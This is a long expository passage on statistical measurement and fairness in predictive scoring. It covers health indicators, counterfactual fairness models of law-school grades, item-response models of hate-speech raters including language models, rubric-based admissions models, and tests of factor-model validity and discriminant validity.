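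The estimated share of people with diabetes who are undiagnosed depends more on how the disease is defined than on the laboratory. Fang and colleagues used two blood tests, fasting glucose and glycated haemoglobin. When a high result on either test counted as diabetes, with an adjustment for ordinary variation, 17.8% of people with diabetes were undiagnosed in the survey's latest period, from 2017 to March 2020. When both results had to be high, the figure was 9.5%. Using the stricter definition would roughly halve the threshold in the measurement model.

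Gwira, Fryar and Gu (2024) report still higher official figures in *Prevalence of Total, Diagnosed, and Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults*. In 2021–2023, 15.8% of American adults had diabetes, and 4.5% had undiagnosed diabetes, or 28% of all cases. Some of this difference may come from the definition, since Fang and colleagues say national estimates have relied on a single high reading.

### Measuring a subsample

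A developer needs the reference measurement only for a random subsample of patients.

Lamb and colleagues found that their laboratory's cystatin C test read too high, so they retested 106 samples on another manufacturer's machine and used the results to correct everybody's values. This raised the share of cystatin C estimates within 30% of measured GFR from 72.5% to 89.5%. The two machines' readings had a correlation of 0.994, so a nearly perfect correlation between indicators did not rule out a serious bias in one of them. If hospitals serving different groups had used different machines, this fault would have made the estimates more biased for some groups than others.

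How many people a study needs to measure depends on the question. In Lamb and colleagues' patients, the errors of the 2021 creatinine equation had a standard deviation of 9.3. A study that measured 100 such patients from each group would estimate the gap in average bias with a standard error of 1.3, so it could easily detect a gap of 7.6. The width of Inker and colleagues' confidence intervals suggests that a study of people with healthier kidneys would need a sample several times larger, because the equation's errors vary more among them.

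Yes-or-no conditions require more testing, since most people in a random sample don't have the condition. A study needs about 80 uninsured diabetics to estimate, within 10 percentage points, what share of them are undiagnosed. If 14% of uninsured people have diabetes, the study must sample about 570 uninsured people, although only those without a diagnosis would need a blood test.

Laboratory tests may account for the smaller part of a study's cost. In England, a cystatin C test costs about £3.80 and a creatinine test £0.43. Measuring GFR takes a four-hour appointment, and recent advice would extend it to seven hours for some patients. Lamb and colleagues report that the appointment's length was a major reason patients refused to take part. They also struggled to recruit Black and South Asian patients, even with translated materials and interpreters. Paying for travel and lost wages could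 therefore improve a fairness check more than buying extra tests would.

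## Test scores and human ratings as indicators

Researchers who want to predict success at university, or to score how hateful a text is, have only grades, test results and other people's judgements to work from. They cannot measure a student's ability the way doctors measure kidney function with an injected tracer, so they have to rely on assumptions to separate real group differences from bias in these records.

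### A latent variable for law students' knowledge

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) predicted American law students' first-year average grade (FYA) using a survey of 21,790 students at 163 law schools. The survey also recorded each student's race, sex, undergraduate grade average (GPA) and score on the law school admission test (LSAT).

They call a prediction counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Leaving race out of the formula does not achieve this, because a student of another race might also have had different schooling and different test scores. The simplest solution is to use only inputs that race and sex do not affect. Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex affect all three academic records, so they postulated a latent variable, knowledge (K), that neither affects:

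K ~ N(0, 1)

GPA ~ N(b_G + λ_G K + δ_G R + ω_G S, σ_G)

LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b_L + λ_L K + δ_L R + ω_L S))

FYA ~ N(λ_F K + δ_F R + ω_F S, 1)

N stands for a normal distribution and Poisson for a distribution of counts. R is race, S is sex, and the λs are loadings. The δs and ωs are direct effects of race and sex on each record, so all three indicators can have DIF.

Unlike the hospital's patients, law school applicants already have some of their indicators. The school can therefore estimate K for a new applicant from GPA, LSAT score, race and sex, then predict first-year grades from K alone.

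Kusner and colleagues also tried a version without a shared latent variable. They used race and sex to predict GPA and LSAT scores and kept the residuals, which measure how far each student's result is above or below the prediction for someone of the same race and sex. They then used the two residuals to predict first-year grades. The table gives each model's error on the 20% of the data held back for testing.

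| Inputs | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| GPA and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Latent knowledge | 0.929 |
| Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

The residuals probably do better than latent knowledge because they keep two pieces of information about each student instead of one. Kusner and colleagues describe the higher errors of both fair models as a small sacrifice of accuracy. But the table measures how well each model predicts recorded first-year grades, which they themselves model as biased by race and sex. If the grades are biased, even a perfect measure of knowledge could predict them worse than a model that also uses race. The errors therefore don't show which model is best at identifying knowledgeable students.

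The fairness check has a similar weakness. Kusner and colleagues assumed that the latent knowledge model was true and used it to simulate the records students would have had with a different race or sex. In this check, the predictions of the first two models in the table changed with race but hardly with sex. A different latent variable model would have produced different simulated records, which might have changed the result of the check.

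### When every group difference counts as bias

The first equation gives K the same distribution in every group, which sets the real difference between groups to zero. This is an assumption, because the earlier proof showed that data alone cannot separate a real group difference from a bias that all the indicators share. Under this assumption, the model attributes every average difference in grades and test scores between the races, or between men and women, to bias in the records.

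Suppose one group averages 0.5 standard deviations lower on every indicator, and 0.3 of that gap is a real difference in knowledge while 0.2 is bias. A model that assumes equal average knowledge corrects for the full 0.5 and so overstates the group's knowledge by 0.3. A model that assumes unbiased indicators understates it by 0.2. If the real difference and the bias run in the same direction, assuming equal knowledge is the better choice only when bias makes up more than half of the recorded gap. Culpepper and colleagues' finding that the SAT mathematics section understates Black students' ability is evidence of some bias in admission tests, but it doesn't show that bias explains the whole gap.

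In practice, the model compares students with others of the same race and sex, which resembles race-norming. Since the 2023 ruling on admissions, an American law school that selected students this way would probably be breaking the law.

Kusner and colleagues also have an ethical argument that does not assume groups are equally knowledgeable. They argue that a real difference in knowledge may result from discrimination that students could not control, and that a fair decision should not pass this difference on. On this view, K is the part of a student's ability that does not depend on race or sex, which is different from what the student knows. K may be a reasonable basis for awarding places, but it would be a poor basis for deciding who needs extra teaching in the first term, because students who had worse schooling would look better prepared than they are.

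Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, and advise treating the models as provisional. Later studies of the same survey still depend on such assumptions. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* uses the same latent variable to adjust an ordinary model's predictions. Among Black and White students, the adjusted predictions had an error of 1.054, compared with 1.086 for predictions from latent knowledge alone, but the paper notes that bias may persist if the latent variable is still related to race. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) found that which predictor counts as fair depends on whether one considers a group imbalance in LSAT scores morally acceptable.

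### Raters with different thresholds

When the indicators are people's judgements, some of the error comes from the person judging. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) models this error for 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The 11,143 raters were Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They answered ten questions about each comment they rated, such as whether it was insulting, whether it dehumanised a group and whether it called for violence.

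Their model extends the item-response curve by adding a term for the rater:

log[P(answer k) / P(answer k − 1)] = η_n − b_i − α_j − t_k

Here η_n is the hatefulness of comment n, and b_i is the difficulty of question i, which is high for a question about genocide because few comments call for genocide. The threshold of rater j, α_j, is high if the rater needs a very hateful comment before choosing a more hateful answer. The term t_k is the difficulty of moving from one answer to the next, for instance from "agree" to "strongly agree". All the questions have a loading of 1.

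If each rater had seen a separate set of comments, the model could not have distinguished a rater with a high threshold from one who happened to get mild comments. Kennedy and colleagues therefore had about four raters rate each ordinary comment, and drew six of the 26 comments each rater saw from a shared reference set. This overlap linked all the raters in one network. The estimated reliability was 94% for both the comments' scores and the raters' thresholds.

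Suppose two comments both have a hatefulness of 1, and raters answer a yes-or-no question with a difficulty of 0 about each. A rater with a threshold of −1 has an 88% probability of saying yes to the first comment, and a rater with a threshold of 1 has a 50% probability of saying yes to the second. Averaging the answers makes the first comment look much more hateful. The model adjusts for the raters' thresholds, so with enough answers its estimates for the two comments are about equal. If everyone who rated a comment has a threshold 1 above average, the adjustment raises the comment's score by 1.

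The adjustment matters because four raters are too few for their differences to cancel out. If thresholds have a standard deviation of 1 among raters, the average threshold of four randomly chosen raters still has a standard deviation of 0.5. For comparison, the article's first version, *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020), gives example scores from −2.99 for a friendly message to 2.69 for a comment saying that members of an ethnic group should be deported or killed.

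That version also described the method as eliminating the raters' bias from the scores. That claim is too strong. The model gives each rater a single threshold, measured relative to the other raters, so it cannot correct a bias that all raters share or a threshold that depends on whom the comment attacks.

The quality checks could hide the second problem. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports that raters were excluded for several reasons, including answers that were too erratic or too uniform for the model, which left 8,472 raters and 39,565 comments. Someone whose threshold varied greatly between target groups could look erratic and be excluded.

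### Whether raters' identities change their ratings

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, tested whether a rater's threshold depends on which group a comment targets. They fitted the model separately to comments targeting Black people and comments targeting white people, then compared the two thresholds for each of 4,276 raters who had rated both.

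For the median Black rater, the odds of choosing a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high when an equally hateful comment targeted Black people rather than white people. For the median white rater, the ratio was 0.97. Individuals varied widely within both groups. The ratio also differed by political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not significantly by income or education.

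A second analysis covered eight racial categories and 55,603 ratings. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters were significantly more likely to rate comments about their own group as hateful. Latino raters were not, although they gave plenty of ratings. (One sentence in the article describes Black and white raters as more lenient towards comments targeting their own group, but this contradicts its results and seems to be a mistake.) Simple agreement statistics would not have shown this pattern, because Black raters agreed with one another about as much as white raters did.

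The model cannot detect a double standard that all raters share, so white raters' ratio of nearly 1 does not mean that they judge both kinds of comment by the same standard. The data determine only the contrast between Black and white raters, an odds ratio of about 1.46 (0.38 on the model's scale). White raters were the largest group, so they are close to the average.

A developer could add rater identity to the scoring model so that a comment's score no longer depended on who rated it. But someone would have to decide which group of raters sets the standard. Choosing Black raters instead of white raters would raise the scores of comments about Black people by about 0.4 relative to comments about white people. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because they think these judgements have no correct answer to compare with. But they in effect choose minority raters as the standard by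 recommending interventions to make majority raters as sensitive as minority raters, whose experience they consider relevant to the task.

Replacing people with language models doesn't avoid this choice. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) gave the same questions to nine large language models and fixed the comments' scores at the values estimated from human ratings. All nine had lower thresholds than the median human rater. In 82 of the 126 combinations of language model and target group, the threshold differed significantly from that language model's overall threshold. For comments targeting Muslims, all nine had lower thresholds than expected. Because the comments' scores come from human ratings, the language models could be too sensitive to these comments, or the human raters could be not sensitive enough.

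The language models' ratings of whether comments called for violence also agreed closely, even though the estimated steps between the answers to that question were out of order. Agreement among raters is therefore weak evidence that a scale works.

### Restricting the model to stated criteria

Another approach limits what a model can learn from biased judgements instead of correcting them. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested it on 1,112 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as the truth, then added an average of b points to men's scores and subtracted the same from women's, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5. They trained models on the altered scores and examined the top 20% of applicants in each model's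 ranking.

The first model used text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes from a document. The individual numbers have no meaning on their own. The second used a rubric of 396 features that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses, seniority at work and the strength of recommendations. A language model extracted these features from the documents.

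The theory explains why the choice of inputs matters. Let Y be the true score, B the added bias and R the inputs. If B is unrelated to the application among people of the same gender, the best prediction of the biased score is

E[Y + B | R] = E[Y | R] + B_f + (B_m − B_f) p(R)

where B_m and B_f are the average bias for men and women, and p(R) is the probability that an applicant with inputs R is male. The model can reproduce the bias only to the extent that its inputs reveal gender.

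Isley and colleagues measured this by rewriting applications with male or female names, pronouns and other cues. With embeddings, changing the apparent gender changed p(R) by 0.91 on average, so the model's predictions should include 91% of the added gap. At b = 2.5, the gap is 5 points, and the model would add about 4.6 points when an applicant appears male. Models trained on the original scores favored women by 0.64 points, which partly offsets this increase.

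Isley and colleagues suggest that this preference arose because the embeddings missed some qualifications that were more common among women, so signs of being female stood in for those qualifications. They also prove that a linear model can show such a preference even when the label is unbiased, which happens when the inputs that change with apparent gender help predict the score.

As the level of bias b increased, the share of women selected by the embedding model fell to almost zero, and the average true score of those selected fell too. The rubric model showed almost no difference between male and female versions of an application. Of the methods compared, it selected the most gender-balanced and highest-scoring groups at every level of bias.

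Removing names and pronouns before computing the embeddings hid gender less well than the rubric did. A model could still rank a random man as more likely to be male than a random woman 81% of the time, compared with 62% for the rubric and 50% for guessing. Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of each application removed the direct effect of apparent gender, but it selected weaker applicants and fewer women than the rubric did. It also removed the preference for women that had served as a proxy for real qualifications.

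The rubric still contains a little information about gender. If there are equal numbers of men and women and the gender predictions are roughly normal, the 62% figure implies that about 4% of the added 5-point gap, or 0.2 points, reaches the average scores of men and women. Comparing two versions of the same application would not detect this effect, because it comes from real differences between men's and women's qualifications.

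The experiment favoured the rubric because its features came from the guide that the officers used for scoring, and the researchers revised them when early predictions differed sharply from the officers' judgements. The rubric therefore contained nearly everything that determined the "true" score. This, together with Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' result on dropping predictors, explains why adding embeddings to the rubric improved predictions of the biased score but worsened predictions of the original one. A more independent test used first-year grades in core quantitative courses for students who enrolled in 2024. When the researchers added bias to those grades, the rubric model still selected students with higher actual grades than the embedding model did.

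The method uses its 396 features as predictors and learns their weights from a single label, with no latent variable. A measurement model would instead estimate applicant quality from several indicators, and could correct a biased indicator if another served as an anchor. A rubric can keep a model from learning a bias that depends on gender alone, but not a bias in how the officers value the criteria.

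Isley and colleagues showed this by adding a bonus for economics, business and engineering majors, most of whom were men, and penalising everyone else. The rubric model still treated male and female versions of an application alike, and it selected more women than the embedding model. But the rubric lists applicants' majors, so the model learned to reward the majors that received the bonus. As the bonus grew, the people the rubric model selected eventually had a lower average true score than those the embedding model selected.

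## Whether the indicators measure one thing, and the right thing

A measurement model assumes that one latent variable explains why the indicators vary together. For the hospital patients, that variable would be a single state of health that affects blood sugar, kidney function, diagnoses and bills. There may be no such state, and even if there is, it may be the wrong basis for deciding who gets extra care.

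### Signs and components

Psychologists call indicators reflective when the construct causes them, as an infection causes a fever and a fast pulse. Formative indicators are components that together make up the construct. The indicators of socioeconomic status are mostly formative. Someone who gets a better-paid job gains status because of the income, and the status did not cause the income. Jacobs and Wallach mention an artist with great wealth and a low income, whose status is higher than the income suggests. One component can be high and the other low without either being wrong.

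The number of illnesses is also a sum of components. A cancer diagnosis adds one to a patient's count whether or not they have diabetes. General frailty may make many diseases more likely, in which case the count partly reflects frailty too.

A factor model gives an indicator weight only if it is correlated with the others. A serious disease that occurs regardless of people's other conditions would have a loading of zero, so having it would not raise a patient's latent score, whereas a simple count of conditions would add one point.

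Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015) argue in *Calling models with causal indicators "measurement models" implies more than they can deliver* that components alone cannot identify a latent variable. They were answering Bainter and Bollen, who would accept any variables that share "conceptual unity" as measures. Rhemtulla and colleagues think a developer who has only income, education and occupation can build an index of status, but would also need data on some effects of status to estimate the index's weights.

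### When indicators share more than illness

Indicators can also be correlated because one causes another. Diabetes damages the kidneys, and failing kidneys cause anaemia. Suppose nothing else connects the three, and the correlation is 0.6 between blood sugar and creatinine and 0.5 between creatinine and anaemia. The correlation between blood sugar and anaemia is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the formula for the loadings gives 0.6 for blood sugar, 1 for creatinine and 0.5 for anaemia. A loading of 1 leaves no error variance, so the latent variable is creatinine itself, and the other two indicators add nothing to the score.

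Shared errors are a more likely problem in hospital records, because hospitals record many things only when a patient comes in. For example, four indicators might each have variance 1: diagnoses, costs, the number of tests, and the result of a blood test given to everyone. Each rises by 0.5 for each unit of illness. The first three also rise by 0.5 for each unit of visiting, a tendency to see doctors that is unrelated to illness. Illness and visiting also have variance 1.

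The covariances are then 0.5 among the first three indicators and 0.25 between each of them and the blood test. A model with one latent variable reproduces these covariances exactly, with loadings of 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.35, but its latent variable is an equal mixture of illness and visiting. The latent score is a weighted sum of the recorded values, and the blood test, the only indicator that visiting does not affect, gets 9% of the total weight. A developer who knew about the shared error would give it about 36%.

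A sick patient who avoids doctors gets too low a score, whatever group they belong to. If one group sees doctors less often than another group that is equally ill, three of the four indicators will be biased against it in the same way.

With four indicators there is a check on the covariances, which dates back to Charles Spearman's work on intelligence in the early twentieth century. If one latent variable explains all the correlations and the relationships are linear, then

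σ_12 σ_34 = σ_13 σ_24 = σ_14 σ_23

In the example, all three products are 0.125, so the check detects no error. If visiting affected only diagnoses and costs, the first product would be 0.125 and the others 0.0625, and a large enough sample would reveal the shared error. The check therefore works best when only two indicators share an error. When three of the four share one, the check detects it only if visiting affects some of them more than others, relative to their loadings.

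The check can also give false alarms. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that indicators fail the check when the latent variable has a curved effect on two of them, even if conditional independence holds. This could easily happen with health records if costs and hospital stays rise steeply among the very ill.

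Their alternative transforms one indicator so that its average matches that of a second indicator at every value of a third. If one latent variable explains everything, the averages must also match at every value of a fourth. In two applications, the results supported a common factor behind four tests of spatial ability and another behind attitudes to four kinds of dishonesty. With normally distributed variables, the new check reduces to the old one, so it would miss the visits too.

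### What a good fit shows

Software summarises the mismatch between the recorded covariances and those the model implies in a single number, χ². If the model is correct, χ² will be about equal to the degrees of freedom, df, which is the number of covariances left over for testing. The two usual fit measures start from the excess:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²_0 − df_0)

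N is the number of people, and the subscript 0 marks a model in which all the indicators are unrelated. A negative excess counts as zero. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the mismatch per degree of freedom. The comparative fit index (CFI) is the share of the unrelated model's mismatch that the latent variable removes.

A wrong model can have a good RMSEA simply because the indicators are weakly correlated, which keeps its errors in reproducing those correlations small. Kraus and Kern's pooled model of 13 kinds of spending had an RMSEA of 0.050 and a CFI of 0.83. The formulas for RMSEA and CFI imply that a model treating all 13 as unrelated would have an RMSEA of only about 0.11.

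In large samples, the χ² test rejects almost any model, which is one reason researchers rely on these indices. *Improving measurement-invariance assessments* (2016) argues that the factor-analytic tradition "fostered disregard of model testing". But stricter tests of fit would not solve the problem with the clinic visits, because that model has an RMSEA of 0 and a CFI of 1. Both indices measure how well the model reproduces the covariances, and different causes can produce the same covariances.

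### Testing for a common cause

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, found a way to test the causal claim using a variable from outside the model. By the structural interpretation they mean that other variables affect the indicators only through the latent variable, and that the indicators themselves affect nothing. (This is a different use of the word from "structural model".) If that is right, then for any other variable Z and any two of its values z and z*, the quantity

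[E(y_i | Z = z) − E(y_i | Z = z*)] / λ_i

must be the same for every indicator i. The reason is that Z can be related to an indicator only through η. If average illness differs by m between people with z and people with z*, the average of indicator i must differ by λ_i m.

When Z is group membership, this means dividing each indicator's recorded gap between groups by its loading and comparing the results, as in tests for differential item functioning (DIF). VanderWeele and Vansteelandt extend the comparison to treatments, predictors and later outcomes. They also show that the equality must hold even without adjusting for confounders, because confounders, too, can affect the indicators only through the latent variable.

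This statistical test can expose the problem with the clinic visits. If an exposure makes people one unit sicker without changing how often they visit the clinic, all four indicators rise by 0.5. Dividing each rise by the indicator's fitted loading gives 0.71 for diagnoses, costs and tests but 1.41 for the blood test, so with enough data the statistical test would reject a model that fits perfectly.

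VanderWeele and Vansteelandt are wary of rejections like this one, caused by correlated errors distorting the loadings, so they offer a second version of the test that does not use estimated loadings. It needs a Z with at least three values and checks whether the indicators differ in the same pattern between each pair of values. An exposure that changed only illness would pass this version. The first version may be more useful to a hospital, because distorted loadings also distort the scores.

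A randomised experiment makes the same idea more powerful. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, show two ways to estimate the loading of indicator j relative to that of indicator 1:

Cov(Z, y_j) / Cov(Z, y_1) or Cov(y_k, y_j) / Cov(y_k, y_1)

The left-hand formula uses the treatment Z and remains valid when the indicators' errors are correlated, provided the treatment affects the indicators only through the latent variable. The right-hand formula uses a third indicator k and requires that its errors be unrelated to those of the other two. A large difference between the two results suggests that one of these assumptions is wrong. In the clinic example, using a drug whose only direct effect was to reduce illness as Z would correctly give the blood test and diagnoses equal loadings, while using costs as the third indicator would make the blood test's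 loading half as large. The care programme would be a poor choice for Z because it changes how often patients see a doctor.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied their test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a widely used questionnaire of five statements. A single factor seems to explain the responses well. An earlier study had found that people in the top third of scores were 26% less likely to die over four years than those in the bottom third. Taken separately, four of the statements were associated with similar reductions, of 15% to 28%. For the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", the reduction was only 2%.

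With data on 12,135 people and death as Z, the test statistic was 57.25, compared with about 4 expected under a common cause. The second version, which combined survival with earlier exercise into four categories, gave 141.73 against an expected 8. A statement with almost no relation to mortality is more than a trivial departure from the model, though a test on a sample this large can reject a model for trivial departures too.

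The rejection does not show which model is right. Older people are more likely to die, and they might also be readier to say they would change nothing, even if they are no more satisfied than younger people. The questionnaire can still be a useful summary, and VanderWeele and Vansteelandt do not suggest abandoning it, but they recommend examining the statements one by one until tests with many treatments and outcomes support a common cause.

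*Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 5,313 patients in 24 trials of common antidepressants, using a 17-item depression scale. The drugs' effects varied widely across items, with a standard deviation nearly as large as the average effect. The effects were largest on six items covering core symptoms such as low mood and guilt.

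The larger change in the six core items looks like a failure of the common-cause assumption, but the model gives every item the same loading. If the core items reflect depression more strongly than the others, a drug that acted only on depression would also change them more. Side effects could also explain some of the variation, since the scale counts sexual and digestive symptoms, which these drugs can cause.

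Treatment causes a similar problem in hospital records. Many patients with heart disease take drugs that lower their cholesterol but do not cure the disease. If doctors prescribe these drugs less often to one group, its members' cholesterol will make them look sicker than equally ill patients in the other group. Boeschoten and colleagues found direct effects of race on several indicators, so the hospital data have in effect already failed VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test with race as Z.

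Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla made the best case for keeping the causal reading in *Toward a causal interpretation of the common factor model* (2017), which predates the test. They argued that the causal reading is what justifies conditional independence and the focus on what the indicators share. Their argument applies when there is already good reason to expect a common cause, so it is compatible with testing for one. It also makes a failed test more serious, because a developer who stops assuming a common cause loses the main reason for trusting the loadings.

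### Is latent health what the programme needs?

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish reliability (whether a measurement gives similar results when repeated) from validity (whether it measures the right thing in a meaningful and useful way). They treat validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. The table applies their scheme to a latent health score for choosing patients.

| Aspect | What to ask | Applied to latent health |
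|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Do repeated measurements agree if the construct has not changed? | A stable patient should score about the same next month |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Dialysis patients should score as sicker than people who come only for check-ups |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Blood tests and bills say little about pain or disability |
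| Convergent validity | Does it agree with well-validated measures of the same construct? | Scores should agree with a full medical examination |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up other constructs? | Scores should not depend on access to care |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts left out of the model? | Sicker patients should be more likely to die or become disabled |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already believe about the construct? | Poorer people should have worse health on average |
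| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | The right patients should get places, and hospitals should not start recording more diagnoses to win them |

Low reliability can expose a bad measure quickly. Jacobs and Wallach describe an experienced New York teacher whose effectiveness score, calculated from his students' test results, rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year. High reliability is less informative, because a patient's poor access to care can be as stable as their illness, so a measure that captures access instead of illness can still give consistent scores.

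Agreement with other measures can be misleading for the same reason. Jacobs and Wallach warn that a crime risk score trained on arrests will probably agree with other scores trained on arrests. Agreement between a latent health score and a count of diagnoses is similarly weak evidence that the score measures health, especially if the count was one of its indicators.

They also cite the hospital score as a failure of discriminant validity, since only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. That figure alone doesn't establish the failure, because Black patients were about 12% of the sample. The score therefore selected them at a higher rate than White patients, though at a lower rate than their illness warranted. The stronger evidence is that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same scores.

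According to Jacobs and Wallach, the care programme is meant to help the patients who would benefit most. The developers assumed that these are the patients with the greatest needs, and then that patients with the greatest needs have the highest costs. No choice of health indicators can fully settle the question of content validity, because measuring health better corrects only the second assumption.

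The sickest patients may not be the ones who would benefit most from extra care. A patient with advanced heart failure may be sicker than one with uncontrolled diabetes, but extra appointments might do more for the one with diabetes. If poor access to care has left more treatable illness in one group, its members could gain more than equally sick patients elsewhere, and a perfect health score would still rank them too low. To estimate benefit, a hospital would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme, preferably in a randomised trial. Even with that estimate, its managers might reasonably give some priority to the sickest.

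### Who chooses the weights

Jacobs and Wallach object to debating values "indirectly in mathematics", where the people affected can hardly take part. Their objection is about definitions of fairness, but it applies just as well to the weights in a health score. A factor model might give kidney function three times the weight of blood pressure because kidney function correlates more strongly with the other indicators. Patients might care more about pain or the risk of dying, but nobody would have asked them. The weights can look like a medical finding because software estimated them.

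Using a single label also means choosing weights. Training on cost gives cost a weight of one and every other indicator a weight of zero, and a developer can do this without discussing it. When Obermeyer and colleagues replaced total cost with chronic conditions, the Black share of the highest-scoring group nearly doubled, so the choice of label was not neutral. With a measurement model, the developer at least has to list the indicators and publish the loadings.

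This is a good argument against treating a single label as neutral, but it does not show that the estimated weights are right. If the indicators reflect one underlying state, the weights are a technical matter, because they determine how precisely the score estimates that state. The value judgement then lies in choosing the state and deciding that it should determine who gets care. But if the indicators are components of need, the weights define need, and correlations cannot show how many points kidney failure should get compared with chronic pain. In that case, it is more honest to choose the weights openly and build an index than to estimate them with a factor model, although people will disagree about the weights.

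### Testing a score without a latent variable

A developer can test whether a score predicts the wrong thing without modelling the intended outcome. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a test in which the developer names one or more permissible proxies for that outcome and one impermissible proxy, such as race. The score passes if it predicts the permissible proxies better than the impermissible one.

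All the outcomes are yes-or-no. For each one, Coston converts the score into a probability with a separate logistic curve, fitted on held-out data. Each person's error on an outcome is the log loss, −log of the probability given to what actually happened. With several permissible proxies, the test ranks the errors within each person and checks whether the impermissible proxy tends to have the larger ones. It repeatedly shuffles each person's errors among the outcomes to estimate how large the impermissible proxy's average rank would be by chance. With only one permissible proxy, a signed-rank test compares the two errors. Failing the test does not prove a score invalid, since the sample may be too small.

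Coston tried this on law school data. The model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether students' first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed easily for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students. It failed for race (white or non-white), which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. A second model, trained to hide race, also failed.

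The table shows how often each model's score ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Outcome | Ordinary model | Model trained to hide race |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades above the median | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Overall grades | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Being white | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The ordinary model's score clearly contains more information about race than about grades. With the second model's score, race is no longer much easier to predict than the permissible outcomes, but the test still gave a p-value of about 1, probably because 93% of the students were white. Guessing "93% likely to be white" for every student gives a log loss of only 0.07 for each white student, while a 50% guess about grades gives a loss of 0.69 for every student. Race therefore has a lower loss than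 both grade outcomes for nearly all white students, even if the score contains no information about race.

Coston argues that fitting a separate curve for each outcome prevents differences in base rates from distorting the comparison, but another of her results suggests that they still do. The score barely predicted high family income (0.54 on the table's scale), yet its loss was lower for income than for grades in 92% of cases. This may be because about 92% of applicants did not have a high income. It would be fairer to compare how much the score improves on a guess that uses only each outcome's base rate.

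Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible proxy. The test did not show that the score predicted re-arrest better than it predicted being under 25, again with a p-value of about 1. Base rates may have contributed, since fewer than a third of the defendants were under 25. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the threshold of 0.025 (adjusted for running two tests). The main text counts this as a failure, but the appendix reports a p-value near zero and a pass for what appears to be the same comparison.

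Coston stresses that passing the test would not have shown that COMPAS predicts crime, because re-arrest may be a poor proxy for crime. The test cannot detect a bias that all the permissible proxies share. A score can also pass despite label bias, because it can considerably understate one group's need and still predict need much better than it predicts group membership.

For the hospital score, spending would be a more informative impermissible proxy than race. A developer could mark the 45% of patients with the highest spending and the 45% with the most chronic conditions, so that the base rates are equal. A score trained on cost would probably predict high spending better than it predicts a high number of chronic conditions, and so fail the test.
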